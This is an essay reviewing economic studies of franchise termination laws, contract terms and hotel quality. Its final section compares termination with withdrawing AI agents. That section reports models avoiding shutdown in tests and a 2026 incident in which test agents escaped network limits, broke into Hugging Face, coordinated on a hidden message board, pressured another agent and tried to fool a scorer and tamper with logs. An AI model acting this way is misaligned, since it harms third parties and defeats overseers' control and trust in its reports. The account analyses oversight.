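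Murry and Newberry find the 8 per cent reassuring because it is close to their own estimates, including one of 8.3 per cent fewer franchises in states with termination laws. But the 8.3 per cent was not statistically significant, so it gives less support than it seems to. Still, 8 per cent is the more believable figure for a big chain, because it fits with the growth of franchising in Iowa after 1992 and does not depend on chains with only a handful of outlets there.

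### Laws that are harder to avoid

Klick and colleagues used the employment figures described earlier to compare many more laws. They sorted the laws by how hard they were to avoid and estimated how much employment in heavily franchised industries fell relative to other industries in the same state. The table gives their estimates as a percentage of the average franchised industry's share of employment, with 95 per cent margins of error that allow for correlation within states.

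| What the state restricted | Fall in franchised industries' share of employment |
|---|---|
| Termination only | 0.5% (± 7.8) |
| Termination and waivers | 4.7% (± 6.1) |
| Termination, waivers, and either choice-of-law or forum clauses | 9.0% (± 8.7) |
| Termination, waivers, and both kinds of clause | 13.5% (± 11.4) |

The estimates rise steadily, as we would expect if franchisors were using choice-of-law clauses to escape termination laws. *Federalism, Variation, and State Regulation of Franchise Termination* (Klick, Kobayashi and Ribstein, 2009) concludes that these laws have a negligible effect unless the state also limits the parties' ability to contract around them.

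By the simpler method, every estimate except the one for termination alone is statistically significant. When Klick and colleagues allowed for correlation within states, only the last two estimates were significant, and none of the increases from one row to the next was significant at the 5 per cent level.

The groups at either end of the table are also very small. The last row depends on Iowa and Washington, so even its wide margin of error is probably too narrow. Only Delaware and D.C. restricted termination alone for as long as their laws lasted, though a few other states did so until they banned waivers. Delaware's law may have had no effect on franchising for a simpler reason than choice-of-law clauses, since the International Franchise Association reads it as covering only distributorships.

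A fall of 13.5 per cent is also hard to believe for an industry that includes independent restaurants. If franchised outlets provided half the industry's jobs, they would have to lose 27 per cent of their staff to cause that fall, even if independent rivals gained none of their customers. Some of the estimated fall may come from the comparison industries Klick and colleagues used, which include building contractors. A building boom in Washington would look like a decline in franchising there.

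Klick and colleagues also estimated that banning choice-of-law clauses reduced employment by about 13 per cent and banning forum clauses reduced it by about 8 per cent. A larger effect from banning choice-of-law clauses makes legal sense, because a forum clause only gives the franchisor a friendlier court, which may still apply the franchisee's home law. But the difference was not significant after allowing for correlation within states, and Minnesota was the only state they counted as banning choice-of-law clauses alone. One of their tables also lists Tennessee's 1989 provision as a ban on forum clauses, while another lists it as a ban on choice-of-law clauses.

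If choice-of-law clauses weaken termination laws this much, researchers should not treat all the laws alike. Murry and Newberry gave Iowa's law the same weight as Virginia's, which does not explicitly ban choice-of-law or forum clauses. Their average effect could therefore combine a large effect in a few states with almost none in the others.

### Should the parties be free to choose?

Klick and colleagues regard choice-of-law clauses as a way for a franchisor and franchisee to escape a law that harms both. Suppose the right to 60 days to cure a default costs a franchisor $6,000 a year in extra inspections and lost sales, and is worth $4,000 a year to the owner in Duluth. The franchisor could offer her $5,000 a year off her royalties if she accepts Florida law, and both would be $1,000 a year better off. A state that bans choice-of-law clauses prevents that bargain.

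The bargain depends on the owner understanding what she is giving up. A clause choosing Florida law does not mention termination, and a first-time buyer in Duluth is unlikely to know that Florida has no good-cause law. If she accepts the clause without a discount, the franchisor gains $6,000 a year and she loses $4,000. Economists can reply that she does not have to negotiate, or even read the clause, because a chain with harsh terms has to charge less to attract buyers, but this is true only if enough other buyers know what the clause takes away.

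## How do franchisors rewrite their contracts when termination is harder?

A franchisor that cannot avoid a termination law can still change the terms it offers new franchisees. The owner in the earlier example could save $36,000 by cheating and had $246,000 in future rents to lose, so a 15 per cent chance of termination was enough to deter her. If a good-cause law cuts that chance to 12 per cent, she will cheat unless she has at least $300,000 to lose. The franchisor can inspect more often to raise the chance again, or it can give her another $54,000 to lose. Cutting her royalty would do this, but the franchisor would bear the whole cost, so it may prefer to make her build a better restaurant.

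### Investment as a bond

Suppose the franchisor requires new owners to add a drive-through lane. It costs $60,000 and earns $8,800 a year for ten years, which is worth about $54,000 today. No owner would build it by choice, so the franchisor may have to take $6,000 off the entry fee to persuade her to sign. But once the lane is open, she has an extra $54,000 in future income to lose if the franchisor terminates her contract, and creating that stake cost the franchisor only $6,000.

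*Investment Requirements in Franchise Contracts as a Self-Enforcing Device* (Sertsios, 2010) argues that the required investment acts as a bond, something valuable that the franchisee forfeits if she breaks the rules. In the paper's model, the franchisor requires a larger investment when the law makes termination harder.

The bond works only if the franchisor can still terminate. The drive-through earns about the same whether the toilets are clean or dirty, so an owner who could never lose it would cut the cleaning as she did before. When Sertsios solves his model without inspections or termination, the owner's effort does not depend on how much she has invested. A lower chance of termination also requires a larger bond. If the chance fell to 6 per cent, the owner in the example would need $600,000 at stake, and at 3 per cent, $1.2 million.

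The bond is also smaller if she can resell what she bought. If she could sell the drive-through equipment for $20,000, termination would cost her only $34,000 of the $54,000.

### Did franchisors ask for more?

Sertsios (2015), *Bonding Through Investments*, reports that franchisors affected by a termination law asked franchisees for higher up-front investments. The figures below come from the 2010 working paper version of this study and may differ from the published ones.

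He first compared what 279 franchisors listed in a Department of Commerce handbook required new franchisees to invest in 1979 and in 1982. Sixty of them had their headquarters in California or Illinois, which passed good-cause laws in 1980. The average requirement rose by a third across the sample, and by about 2.1 per cent more among those 60 than among the others. The average requirement was about $50,000, so the difference was roughly $1,000.

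The 2.1 per cent increase is for a chain operating in 16 states, the average. The same estimates imply an increase of about 9 per cent for a chain in one state and a decrease for a chain in more than 21. Sertsios suggests that a chain in many states can more easily avoid its home state's law. That could explain a smaller increase, but it would not explain a decrease. The difference between small and large chains was not statistically significant, so the decrease may be due to chance.

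His second comparison used 10,047 yearly observations on 2,017 franchisors from 1994 to 2009, after all the laws had passed. Franchisors based in states with good-cause laws asked for 4.8 per cent more than others in the same industry, or about $5,800 on the median requirement of $120,000. The estimated effect of the law was statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Sertsios thinks the second figure is larger because franchisors take time to adjust. When he started the first comparison in 1978, to include any franchisors that had adjusted before the laws passed, the increase went from 2.1 to 4.5 per cent. But only 224 franchisors appeared in both years, and the result was no longer statistically significant after he corrected for the small number of industries.

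Building costs could explain some of this. The requirement includes fitting out the premises and sometimes the lease. Sertsios classified franchisors by headquarters location, and on average 32 to 46 per cent of a chain's outlets are in its home state. The states with good-cause laws include California, Connecticut, Hawaii and New Jersey, where property is expensive, and he did not adjust for local prices. The comparison of 1979 with 1982 is less affected by this problem because it follows the same franchisors, but it could still be misleading if costs rose faster in California than elsewhere.

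The law may also have made owners more willing to invest, because they had less reason to fear losing the restaurant before their investment paid off. Franchisors could then ask for better premises without driving applicants away, even if no owner ever considered cheating. Sertsios excludes this possibility by assuming that franchisors never terminate unfairly. He defends the assumption by citing their reputations and evidence that established chains keep a stable share of company-owned outlets. But that share could also stay stable if franchisors resold the restaurants they seized.

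The published article adds that the increase was particularly large in small chains, whose franchisees would find it harder to reuse investments such as custom signs and counters elsewhere. This fits the idea of a bond, but it also fits the idea that the law reassured owners, because those with the least saleable equipment had the most to fear from an unfair termination. The bond theory does not clearly predict a larger increase in small chains either, because if each dollar invested in a small chain is a stronger bond, its franchisor needs to ask for fewer extra dollars.

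### Higher royalties and more work for the franchisor

A franchisor can instead do more of the quality control itself. Brickley's *Royalty Rates and Upfront Fees in Share Contracts* (2002) found that franchisors based in states with termination laws charged royalties "around 1% higher" and lower initial fees than those based elsewhere. This presumably means one percentage point, such as 6 per cent of sales instead of 5, or an extra $10,000 a year for an owner with $1 million in annual sales.

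His explanation relies on two-sided moral hazard, which arises when a business depends on work by both sides and neither can fully check the other's. In a franchise, the owner has to run a clean restaurant, and the franchisor has to inspect, train and advertise. Each side's share of the sales rewards it for doing its part. If a law weakens the threat of termination, the franchisor has to work harder to keep up standards, so the contract gives it a larger share. The franchisor lowers the initial fee because a franchise with a higher royalty is worth less to a buyer.

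A higher royalty also reduces what an owner would lose on termination. If the owner in the example paid an extra $10,000 a year, her annual rents would fall from $40,000 to $30,000 and her stake from $246,000 to about $184,000. The chance of termination needed to deter her would rise from 15 to about 20 per cent. The franchisors Brickley describes would therefore have to inspect much more effectively to get the same compliance, whereas those Sertsios describes rely on the owner having more to lose.

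Sertsios found no statistically significant difference in royalties between states with and without a law restricting termination, and concluded that franchisors adjust investment requirements instead. His estimates are too imprecise to contradict Brickley. For a chain operating in only a few states, he estimated that the royalty was about 0.6 percentage points higher where there was a law, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, a range that includes both zero and Brickley's figure.

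Franchisors may have had other reasons to move money from the initial fee to the royalty. Klein suspected they feared having to refund a large fee after a termination, and they are less likely to have to refund royalties the owner has already paid out of past sales. Or franchisors may charge more because a franchise that is hard to lose is worth more to the buyer.

The difference may also have existed before the laws. Lafontaine and Shaw's *The Dynamics of Franchise Contracting* followed about 1,000 franchisors from 1980 to 1992 and found that they changed their royalties and fees infrequently and in no consistent direction. This suggests that few franchisors already operating when a law passed changed their royalties in response. Newer franchisors could have set theirs with the law in mind, but a comparison between states cannot show whether they did.

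### Hotels far from headquarters

Distance can weaken the threat of termination much as a law can, because a franchisor will probably inspect faraway franchisees less often. *An Empirical Analysis of Self-Enforcement Mechanisms* (Kosová and Sertsios, 2016) tested whether hotel companies compensate by giving distant franchisees more to lose. The study covered 5,547 franchised hotels that opened in the US under 85 brands between 2000 and 2008.

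Hotel owners keep their buildings after a termination, so Kosová and Sertsios first checked whether a larger hotel has more to lose. Hotels that changed parent company lost slightly more than two months' revenue, mostly because they closed rooms for renovation. Among newly opened hotels that left their first company, the average loss was about $389,000 for those far from its headquarters and $224,000 for those closer. The renovation itself would cost the average hotel in the sample between $316,000 and $868,000, and it costs nearly twice as much per room in a high-quality hotel. Some of these owners probably left by choice, but an owner terminated by the franchisor would face similar costs.

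A hotel counted as distant if it was more than about 1,500 miles from its franchisor's headquarters. Distant hotels had two or three more rooms than closer hotels of the same brand, which averaged 92 rooms. Their odds of being in a high-quality tier were also 21 per cent higher, which would raise an average hotel's chance from 23 to about 27 per cent.

The table shows how much more revenue distant hotels earned as Kosová and Sertsios adjusted for more of the differences between hotels.

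| Comparison | Extra revenue of distant hotels |
|---|---|
| All franchised hotels in similar locations | 34% |
| Hotels of the same brand | 3.8% |
| Hotels of the same brand, with the same amenities and number of rooms | 1.9% (not statistically significant) |

Most of the 34 per cent comes from the mix of brands, since companies tend to put their more expensive brands further from headquarters. Kosová and Sertsios interpret this as evidence that franchisors use rents in place of monitoring, choosing a larger or better hotel that earns more so that the owner is more careful not to lose it.

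A simpler explanation is that people who travel a long way to a hotel want different things, or that a company opens a distant hotel only if it will be large enough to justify the effort. Kosová and Sertsios tried to rule this out with 488 hotels that the companies managed themselves. The managers of these hotels are employees with no investment to lose, so if the bond explains the link between distance and size, distance should not affect the size of these hotels. The distant ones had about 7 per cent fewer rooms than the closer ones, but the margin of error was roughly 30 percentage points, so the test can't rule out an increase of 3 per cent, which is all they found among franchised hotels of the same brand.

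They had exact distances for one company, which opened 1,177 of the hotels. Its hotels had about 6 per cent more rooms for every extra 1,000 miles from headquarters, while distance to the nearest regional office made no clear difference. This fits with inspectors working from headquarters. But with a single headquarters, distance is hard to separate from region. If the company were based on the east coast, its distant hotels would all be in the west, where hotels might be larger for other reasons.

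The extra rooms also seem too few to replace much monitoring. If the loss on termination rises in line with revenue, a hotel with 3 per cent more rooms has about 3 per cent more to lose, enough to offset a fall in the chance of termination from 20 per cent to about 19.4 per cent. If headquarters inspected distant hotels half as often, their owners would need about twice as much to lose. The better quality tier adds more, but only a few extra hotels per hundred were in it.

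Distance made less difference in states with good-cause laws. Distant hotels had about 3.8 per cent more rooms than closer ones in states without such laws, but only about 1.2 per cent more in states with them. Kosová and Sertsios explain that a franchisor needs frequent inspections to prove good cause, so in a distant hotel the threat of termination may become too weak for a larger bond to be worth requiring. The result gives the bond argument little support, because the argument could also have explained the opposite result. The 2010 working paper had suggested that distance and a termination law might each strengthen the other's effect on investment.

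### Who pays for the new terms

Brickley found that franchisees seemed to pay more overall for a franchise in states with termination laws, and concluded that the higher price offset at least some of what they would otherwise have gained from the laws. Franchisors also bear a cost if they have to lower their fees to compensate buyers for an unprofitable drive-through. Sertsios expects franchisors to be worse off even with the new terms, because some potential franchisees will go elsewhere.

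A larger investment also excludes people who cannot raise the money. Fan, Kühn and Lafontaine (2016), in *Financial Constraints and Moral Hazard*, studied 934 chains and the housing wealth that potential franchisees could borrow against. They estimated that a 30 per cent fall in that wealth would delay a chain's first franchise by about four months and leave the chain with about 9 per cent fewer outlets after ten years. They explain this partly by banks turning away applicants with too little collateral. Their other reason resembles the bond argument: owners who could lose their houses work harder, so a franchisor has less reason to franchise to people without one. They did not study termination laws, but their results suggest that asking for more money up front can slow a chain's growth.

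The extra demands may fall mainly on newcomers. In a small sample of Texas hotels, Kosová and Sertsios found that distance strongly affected a hotel's size when the owner had only one hotel, but had a much weaker effect when the owner had several. They suggest that franchisors trust owners they already know. An owner with several hotels also has more to lose if she falls out with the franchisor, so the franchisor may not need to ask her for a larger hotel.

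The lower initial fees that Brickley found would help applicants with little money, but the fee is a small part of the cash they need. In Sertsios's later data, the median fee was $22,000. If a termination law added $5,800 to the median investment, a franchisor would have to cut that fee by about a quarter so that a new owner needed no more cash than before.

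## Do outlets keep lower standards where termination is restricted?

Economists who count outlets infer from a fall in their number that owners would have neglected their standards, but they do not measure the standards. Suppose a good-cause law leads a franchisor to inspect its hotels twice as often. The hotels may stay as clean as before, but their number falls because some sites are no longer worth franchising at the higher cost. If the franchisor tolerates dirtier hotels instead, the number may not change. Researchers have to measure standards to find out whether owners keep lower ones where termination is harder.

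Ayal and Benoliel compared guests' ratings of 3,442 franchised hotels and found no significant evidence that hotels were better in states that allow termination at will than in states that require good cause. Theirs seems to be the only published study to compare quality under the two kinds of law, so the answer depends heavily on how strong their evidence is.

### Half a million guest ratings

They chose hotels because free-riding should be worst where customers rarely return. From a list of ten national hotel chains, they kept Days Inn, Super 8 and Ramada, the only three that were entirely franchised and had more than 400 US hotels. They compared each of Ramada's three tiers separately, from budget hotels that typically have no restaurant to full-service hotels near airports and city centres.

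They then looked up each hotel on the booking site Expedia, where guests score service, cleanliness and overall satisfaction from 1 to 5. The hotels had 507,644 reviews in total. Only people who booked and paid through Expedia can leave a review. Ayal and Benoliel think this makes fake reviews too expensive for owners, which is doubtful because an owner who books his own room gets back everything except Expedia's commission. But fake reviews would distort the comparison only if owners posted more of them in one group of states, and there is no obvious reason they would.

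The table shows the average hotel rating in the 17 good-cause states minus the average in the 33 others, so a plus sign means that hotels in good-cause states did better. Ayal and Benoliel did not publish margins of error, so the last column gives rough estimates. These assume that the ratings of a chain's hotels have a standard deviation of about half a point, which roughly fits the spread they report for Days Inn.

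| Chain | Hotels (good-cause / at-will states) | Service | Cleanliness | Overall satisfaction | Rough margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days Inn | 490 / 989 | −0.019 | +0.005 | −0.020 | ± 0.05 |
| Super 8 | 631 / 928 | +0.049 | +0.067 | +0.058 | ± 0.05 |
| Ramada Hotel | 112 / 190 | +0.052 | +0.062 | +0.067 | ± 0.12 |
| Ramada Limited | 31 / 51 | +0.014 | +0.001 | −0.003 | ± 0.22 |
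| Ramada Plaza | 9 / 11 | −0.020 | +0.003 | −0.042 | ± 0.44 |

Hotels in at-will states had the higher average on five of the 15 measures, but never by more than 0.042 points.

Ayal and Benoliel tested each difference with a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks a chain's hotels from worst to best and checks whether one group of states tends to rank higher. None of the 15 tests found that hotels ranked significantly higher in at-will states. The reported p-values run from 28 to 97 per cent, so even the smallest is consistent with chance. Super 8 was an exception. The footnote on it is confusingly worded, but it seems to mean that Super 8 hotels rated better in good-cause states, and that the difference was significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level.

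An average can hide a group of very bad hotels, so they also sorted the hotels into low, middle and high ratings and compared the proportions. They used a chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, which is more reliable for small groups such as the 20 Ramada Plazas. They published the full results only for overall satisfaction at Days Inn. In good-cause states, 20.2 per cent of its hotels had low ratings and 12.2 per cent had high ratings, compared with 19.7 and 15.3 per cent elsewhere. They found no significant difference with either test and say the other chains gave similar results.

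They call these "multiple econometric methods", but none adjusts for anything except chain and tier. A hotel's age, price and location could all affect its ratings. Review counts suggest that the hotels in the two groups of states differed. Ramada Limited hotels averaged 277 reviews in good-cause states and 167 elsewhere, and three of the other four groups also had more reviews per hotel in good-cause states. Those hotels may have been larger or busier. A busy hotel has more money for repairs but also more wear, so it is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the ratings.

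### How large a difference could they have missed?

The study is less precise than its half a million reviews make it look. Each hotel counts once in the tests, however many guests reviewed it, and Days Inn and Super 8 make up 88 per cent of the hotels. The three measures also overlap, since a guest who finds hair in the shower will probably mark down both cleanliness and overall satisfaction. The 15 tests therefore provide about as much evidence as two good tests and three weak ones.

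The margins in the table are also too small because hotels in the same state share conditions, like the counties in the fast-food study, so they are not independent observations. If the state accounts for 5 per cent of the variation among Days Inns, their margin rises from about 0.05 to about 0.08. Overall satisfaction at Days Inn could then be as much as 0.1 points lower in good-cause states without the tests detecting it.

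If neglect lowered a hotel's score by half a point, an average Days Inn would fall to about the bottom sixth of the chain. If a good-cause law led one owner in five to neglect a hotel that badly, the chain's average would fall by 0.1 points, and Ayal and Benoliel could have missed even a drop of that size at Days Inn.

Combining all five groups, weighted by precision, gives a tighter limit. Hotels in good-cause states scored about 0.02 points higher on overall satisfaction, with a margin of error of perhaps 0.07 after the same allowance for shared conditions. This does not rule out a drop in ratings of up to 0.05 points due to the law, equivalent to one extra neglected hotel in ten. The study therefore makes a collapse in standards very unlikely, but a franchisor would still care about one hotel in ten. Ayal and Benoliel go too far when they write that "it is safe to say that good-cause statutes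 do not diminish customer satisfaction".

### What guests don't rate

Guests notice only some of what the operations manual requires. In the lawsuit over their Minnesota hotels, the Pooniwalas complained that Wyndham's inspectors often focused on promotional materials and on whether the hotel served particular brands at breakfast, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. They also alleged that Wyndham received kickbacks on the breakfast items, but the court did not decide whether it had. An owner who switched to a cheaper cereal would violate the manual, but few guests would lower their rating because of it.

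Lafontaine and Raynaud thought the threat of termination matters most for this kind of rule. Guest ratings cover the parts of the job that an owner already has some reason to do well. If owners in good-cause states bought more unapproved supplies or skipped more national promotions, the comparison of Expedia ratings would probably look the same.

Ratings also depend on what guests expect for their money. An owner who stops replacing worn mattresses and cuts the room rate from $70 to $55 may keep the same score, even though the rooms are worse and the brand's image suffers. Ayal and Benoliel compared hotels within the same tier, which limits this problem, but they had no data on prices.

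### Why the ratings might be equal

Even if ratings are about the same in both groups of states, the threat of termination may still matter. No state bans termination, and a dirty hotel is good cause for it everywhere. The comparison therefore tests only whether franchisors need to be able to terminate at will. Several possible explanations for equal ratings are compatible with owners keeping up standards because they fear losing the franchise.

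One explanation that does undermine the deterrence argument is that hotel owners were never very tempted to cut corners. Some guests do come back, such as sales staff who visit the same town every month, and an owner with $4 million in a building has reasons to look after it regardless of the brand. If these incentives are enough to keep most hotels clean, the threat of termination adds little, at least in that industry.

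Ayal and Benoliel think that online reviews have replaced the threat of termination. A traveller who will never return can still warn the next one, so a bad hotel loses bookings it would once have kept. Their companion article, *Revitalizing the case for good cause statutes*, sets out four conditions for this to work. Customers must be willing to write reviews without payment, the site must help readers cope with the number of reviews, readers must be able to trust the reviews, and the reviews must influence what people buy. They argue that hotel reviews meet all four.

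The evidence is strongest for the last condition. Ayal and Benoliel cite a study by Chris Anderson in which a 1 per cent improvement in a hotel's online reputation was associated with 1.42 per cent more revenue. At that rate, a motel with $500,000 in annual revenue whose rating fell by 5 per cent, from 3.4 to about 3.2, would lose about $35,500 a year. An owner who caused the fall by saving $36,000 on cleaning would gain almost nothing. The estimate probably overstates the effect of reviews, because a hotel that improves its rooms also wins back guests who never read them. Ayal and Benoliel also cite a survey in which 92 per cent of 7,000 TripAdvisor users had avoided a place because of its reviews, but people who use a review site are bound to be more influenced by reviews than most.

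If reviews do replace the threat of termination, Rubin and Klein may have been right about franchising in the 1970s but wrong about hotels now. Ayal and Benoliel accept that they cannot tell, because they have no ratings from before review sites existed. They predict that good-cause laws could still lower standards in industries with neither regular customers nor effective reviews. Michael (2009), in *Franchising*, lists the industries where franchising is prominent, and most have regular customers, online reviews or both. The consumer industries are restaurants, lodging, car repair, estate agency, hair styling and specialty retailing, and the business services include commercial cleaning, printing and tax preparation. Motorway restaurants may be the most likely exception, since drivers are unlikely to compare ratings before taking an exit.

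Inspections and fees might also be enough to keep standards up. All three chains that Ayal and Benoliel studied belonged to Wyndham, so they probably had similar inspection systems. In any state, an owner could face inspection charges and suspensions from the reservation system, like those the Pooniwalas described, long before a court had to decide whether there was good cause for termination.

This explanation is mostly consistent with the deterrence argument. An owner pays an inspection fee partly because refusing to pay is a default, which eventually leads to termination. Wyndham terminated the Pooniwalas' Super 8 even though Minnesota requires good cause. The explanation does contradict the claim that the threat works only if the franchisor can terminate without a reason.

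The power to terminate at will seems to add little in these chains anyway, judging by their contracts. Ayal and Benoliel found that the 2013 disclosure documents for Days Inn and Super 8 let the franchisor end a franchise for convenience, but only on six months' notice, about twice what Minnesota requires for a termination with good cause. A franchisor could therefore remove a dirty hotel sooner by proving good cause in Minnesota than by terminating for convenience in Florida. The right to terminate for convenience is more useful against an owner who has done nothing wrong.

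If choice-of-law clauses let franchisors escape the laws, some hotels in the good-cause group had no real protection. The two groups would then look alike because owners in both could lose their franchises almost as easily, and the similarity would not count against the deterrence argument. Ayal and Benoliel rule out waivers as an explanation, since most of the statutes void them, but they did not consider choice-of-law clauses. If half the hotels in good-cause states were unprotected, a fall of 0.1 points among the others would lower the group's average by only 0.05. They could have checked by comparing Minnesota, Iowa and Washington, which restrict these clauses, with states that do not, but they combined all 17.

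Franchisors may also have offset the laws by having owners invest more, which gives them more to lose, as Sertsios suggests both alone and with Kosová. The deterrence argument would again hold, because owners would be keeping their hotels clean for fear of losing the larger investment. A comparison of hotels that opened leaves out people who could not afford that investment.

Comparisons of hotel quality also leave out the hotels that a franchisor decided not to open. If franchisors avoid doubtful sites where they cannot easily remove the owner, the hotels that do open should be better on average than the full group would have been, even before the law affects how owners behave. Suppose 100 hotels would average 3.40 without a law, and the law stops eight of them, which would average 2.90, from opening. The other 92 would average 3.44. If each of those then got worse by 0.04 points, the average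 would return to 3.40.

If the deterrence argument is right, a franchisor that cares about its brand should have equal ratings but fewer outlets where termination is restricted. The falls in outlet numbers reported by Klick and colleagues would then result from franchisors keeping standards up. The hotels in Ayal and Benoliel's sample fit this loosely. The 17 good-cause states had about 39 per cent of the US population but only 37 per cent of the hotels, or roughly 10 per cent fewer hotels per head. This is weak evidence, because the location of budget hotels depends more on motorways and tourists than on residents, and the sample covers only three chains.

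### Changes in the law

A study that followed the same outlets before and after a change in the law would avoid many of these problems, because it would compare each hotel or restaurant with itself. No such study seems to exist, whether of guest ratings, hygiene scores or franchisors' own inspection results. Iowa passed its law in 1992, before travellers could rate hotels online, and most of the laws were decades old by the time they could. Researchers have compared franchised outlets with company-run ones, but a difference between the two in the same state shows the effect of ownership on quality, not of the termination law.

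California's 2016 change is recent enough to study with online reviews. Researchers could also use county health departments' hygiene scores for restaurants, which would extend the test beyond hotels and avoid relying on customers' opinions. But the change only tightened an existing good-cause rule, so its effect on standards may be small. It also reached franchisees slowly, because older fixed-term contracts stay under the old rules until they are renewed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The New California Franchise Relations Act*, 2015).

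With 20-year contracts, about 5 per cent come up for renewal each year, so about 15 per cent of a chain's existing outlets would have come under the new rules by the end of 2018. If standards at those outlets had fallen by 0.2 points, the chain's average rating in California would have dropped by only 0.03. A researcher would do better to compare outlets in the same chain and state whose contracts began in 2015 with those whose contracts began in 2016, since the contracts are nearly the same age. That would require contract dates for individual outlets, which franchisors do not have to publish. The researcher would also need to check whether franchisors hurried to sign renewals before the deadline.

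## Can the threat of withdrawal make an AI agent follow its instructions?

A company that trains an AI model can set rules for using it and cut off customers who break them, much as a franchisor can terminate a restaurant owner's franchise. Some customers use the model to run AI agents, programs that take a general instruction, plan the steps and carry them out with tools such as a web browser. If an agent doesn't follow its instructions, the customer or the developer can stop it. But termination works in franchising mostly because the remaining owners fear it. Withdrawal can work the same way only if someone would lose from it and takes that loss into account.

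Suppose a travel company uses agents to handle refunds. The developer trained the model and controls access to it. The travel company pays for access and writes the agents' instructions. On a busy day it runs 1,000 instances, or separate copies of the model, each dealing with different customers. The developer is roughly like the franchisor, and the travel company is roughly like the franchisee. An instance is more like one of the franchisee's cleaners.

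The comparison with franchising is imperfect because the developer also trained the agent that does the work. A franchisor that finds a dirty floor can reasonably blame the franchise owner. If an instance refuses valid refunds, the cause may be the travel company's instructions or the developer's training. A developer that cut off the travel company for a fault in the model would be punishing a firm that could not have prevented the fault.

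### What an instance has to lose

An instance normally owns nothing it could forfeit. It earns no wage, and it usually stops running when its task ends, however well it did. In the terms used earlier for franchisees, its W is zero, so even certain termination would not outweigh a small gain from breaking the rules.

Even that comparison assumes that an instance weighs gains and losses as an owner does. Kolt (2025) doubts this in *Governing AI Agents*, which analyzes AI agents using the law and economics of people who act on behalf of others. Someone who hires a human agent can end the relationship, seek legal penalties or damage the agent's reputation. Kolt expects these sanctions to do little to deter AI agents, because they do not by default value money, freedom or a good name. He quotes the legal scholars Lemley and Casey, who wrote that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed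 to maximize".

Kolt also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A human agent who does harm has often put their own interests first, but an AI agent may lack the ability to do the job. His example is a customer service agent that gives wrong information about a company's policies because the situation is unfamiliar. Threatening to stop the agent would not help, just as threatening to terminate a franchisee would not help if she could not bake.

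Some evidence suggests that AI models can behave as if they had preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which models chose much as textbook economics predicts, but also work questioning whether their preferences are stable. They consider the evidence insufficient and warn that findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Hadfield, who wrote the 1990 account of incomplete franchise contracts described earlier, sees a similar gap in AI training. A developer cannot specify in advance everything it wants to reward, so it cannot be sure what goal the model has learned, whereas a franchisor can assume that a restaurant owner wants to keep a profitable restaurant.

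Hadfield and Koh also note that some models have acted in tests to avoid being shut down or replaced. A threat of withdrawal would not necessarily make such a model obedient. The model might conceal a breach, just as a franchise owner who fears termination can hide the dirt from the inspector instead of cleaning the floor.

### Stopping one copy

When a franchisor terminates one owner in a chain of 1,000, the other 999 may hear about it and clean more carefully, but when the travel company stops one of its 1,000 instances, the rest carry on as before. If the same flaw makes each instance pay out $50 a day in refunds it should have refused, the company loses $50,000 a day. Stopping one instance saves $50 of that, or nothing if the company starts another copy to handle the work.

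Stopping an instance is still worthwhile if it is about to do something expensive, such as refunding a whole year's bookings, but this doesn't deter or correct the other copies. To correct them, the company has to change their instructions or the developer has to change the model.

AI has an advantage over franchising here, because a franchisor has to persuade 1,000 owners one at a time, while one successful change to a model can reach every copy. But the copies also share faults. Hadfield and Koh point out that when firms use copies of the same agent, the agents' errors may be correlated and so fail to cancel out across the economy.

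Copying also makes it hard to punish an agent by blacklisting it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that has broken a contract, perhaps by accident, should be permanently blacklisted. Blacklisting one instance would achieve little, because its owner could start another. Blacklisting the whole model would affect every company that uses it, including those whose instructions prevent the fault.

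### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were doing cybersecurity exercises and were not supposed to have internet access. Most came from one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They got around the restrictions and communicated with one another on an improvised message board.

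About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt, who works for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the incident with two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models.

OpenAI had already removed the board once without dealing with the agents' tendency to use one. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service, and the security team rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the board. The response leaders did not know how important the board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board.

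Stopping a single instance probably would not have worked any better, because other agents could have used what it had posted to continue its work. After OpenAI discovered the intrusion, it stopped the test runs, quarantined the model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which every copy shares), and delayed training other models.

The argument for withdrawing the whole model is that the behaviour probably came partly from its training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The training had then reinforced this behaviour, much as a franchisor might reward managers for high sales without asking how they achieved them. Terminating one manager would not correct others trained the same way. Even withdrawing the model might not have been enough, because agents running another model, GPT-5.6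 Sol, copied some of Hugging Face's private data.

It may also make sense to withdraw only one type of run. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software in the same kind of test could reduce models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The same weights might therefore be safe enough in one setting and dangerous in another. OpenAI measured this itself, on the exercises that had caused the trouble, so the result may not apply to other tasks.

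The copies did not all behave alike either. Some read the board, judged that the others were doing something wrong and refused to join in. One hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Copies with the same weights can therefore act differently depending on what they have read, but a developer cannot rely on stopping only the offenders, because the next copy may read the same messages and do the same.

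The agents did respond to how they expected the test to score them. Most already had the correct answer but believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face. The scorer did not check this, and they gained nothing. Greenblatt reports that they also tried to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. A threat to deduct points might have influenced these agents more than a threat to stop them, but it could also have given them another reason to deceive the scorer.

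Changing what agents are rewarded for may work better than threatening withdrawal. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks as they kept trying. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of training scores that reward an agent for recognising a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

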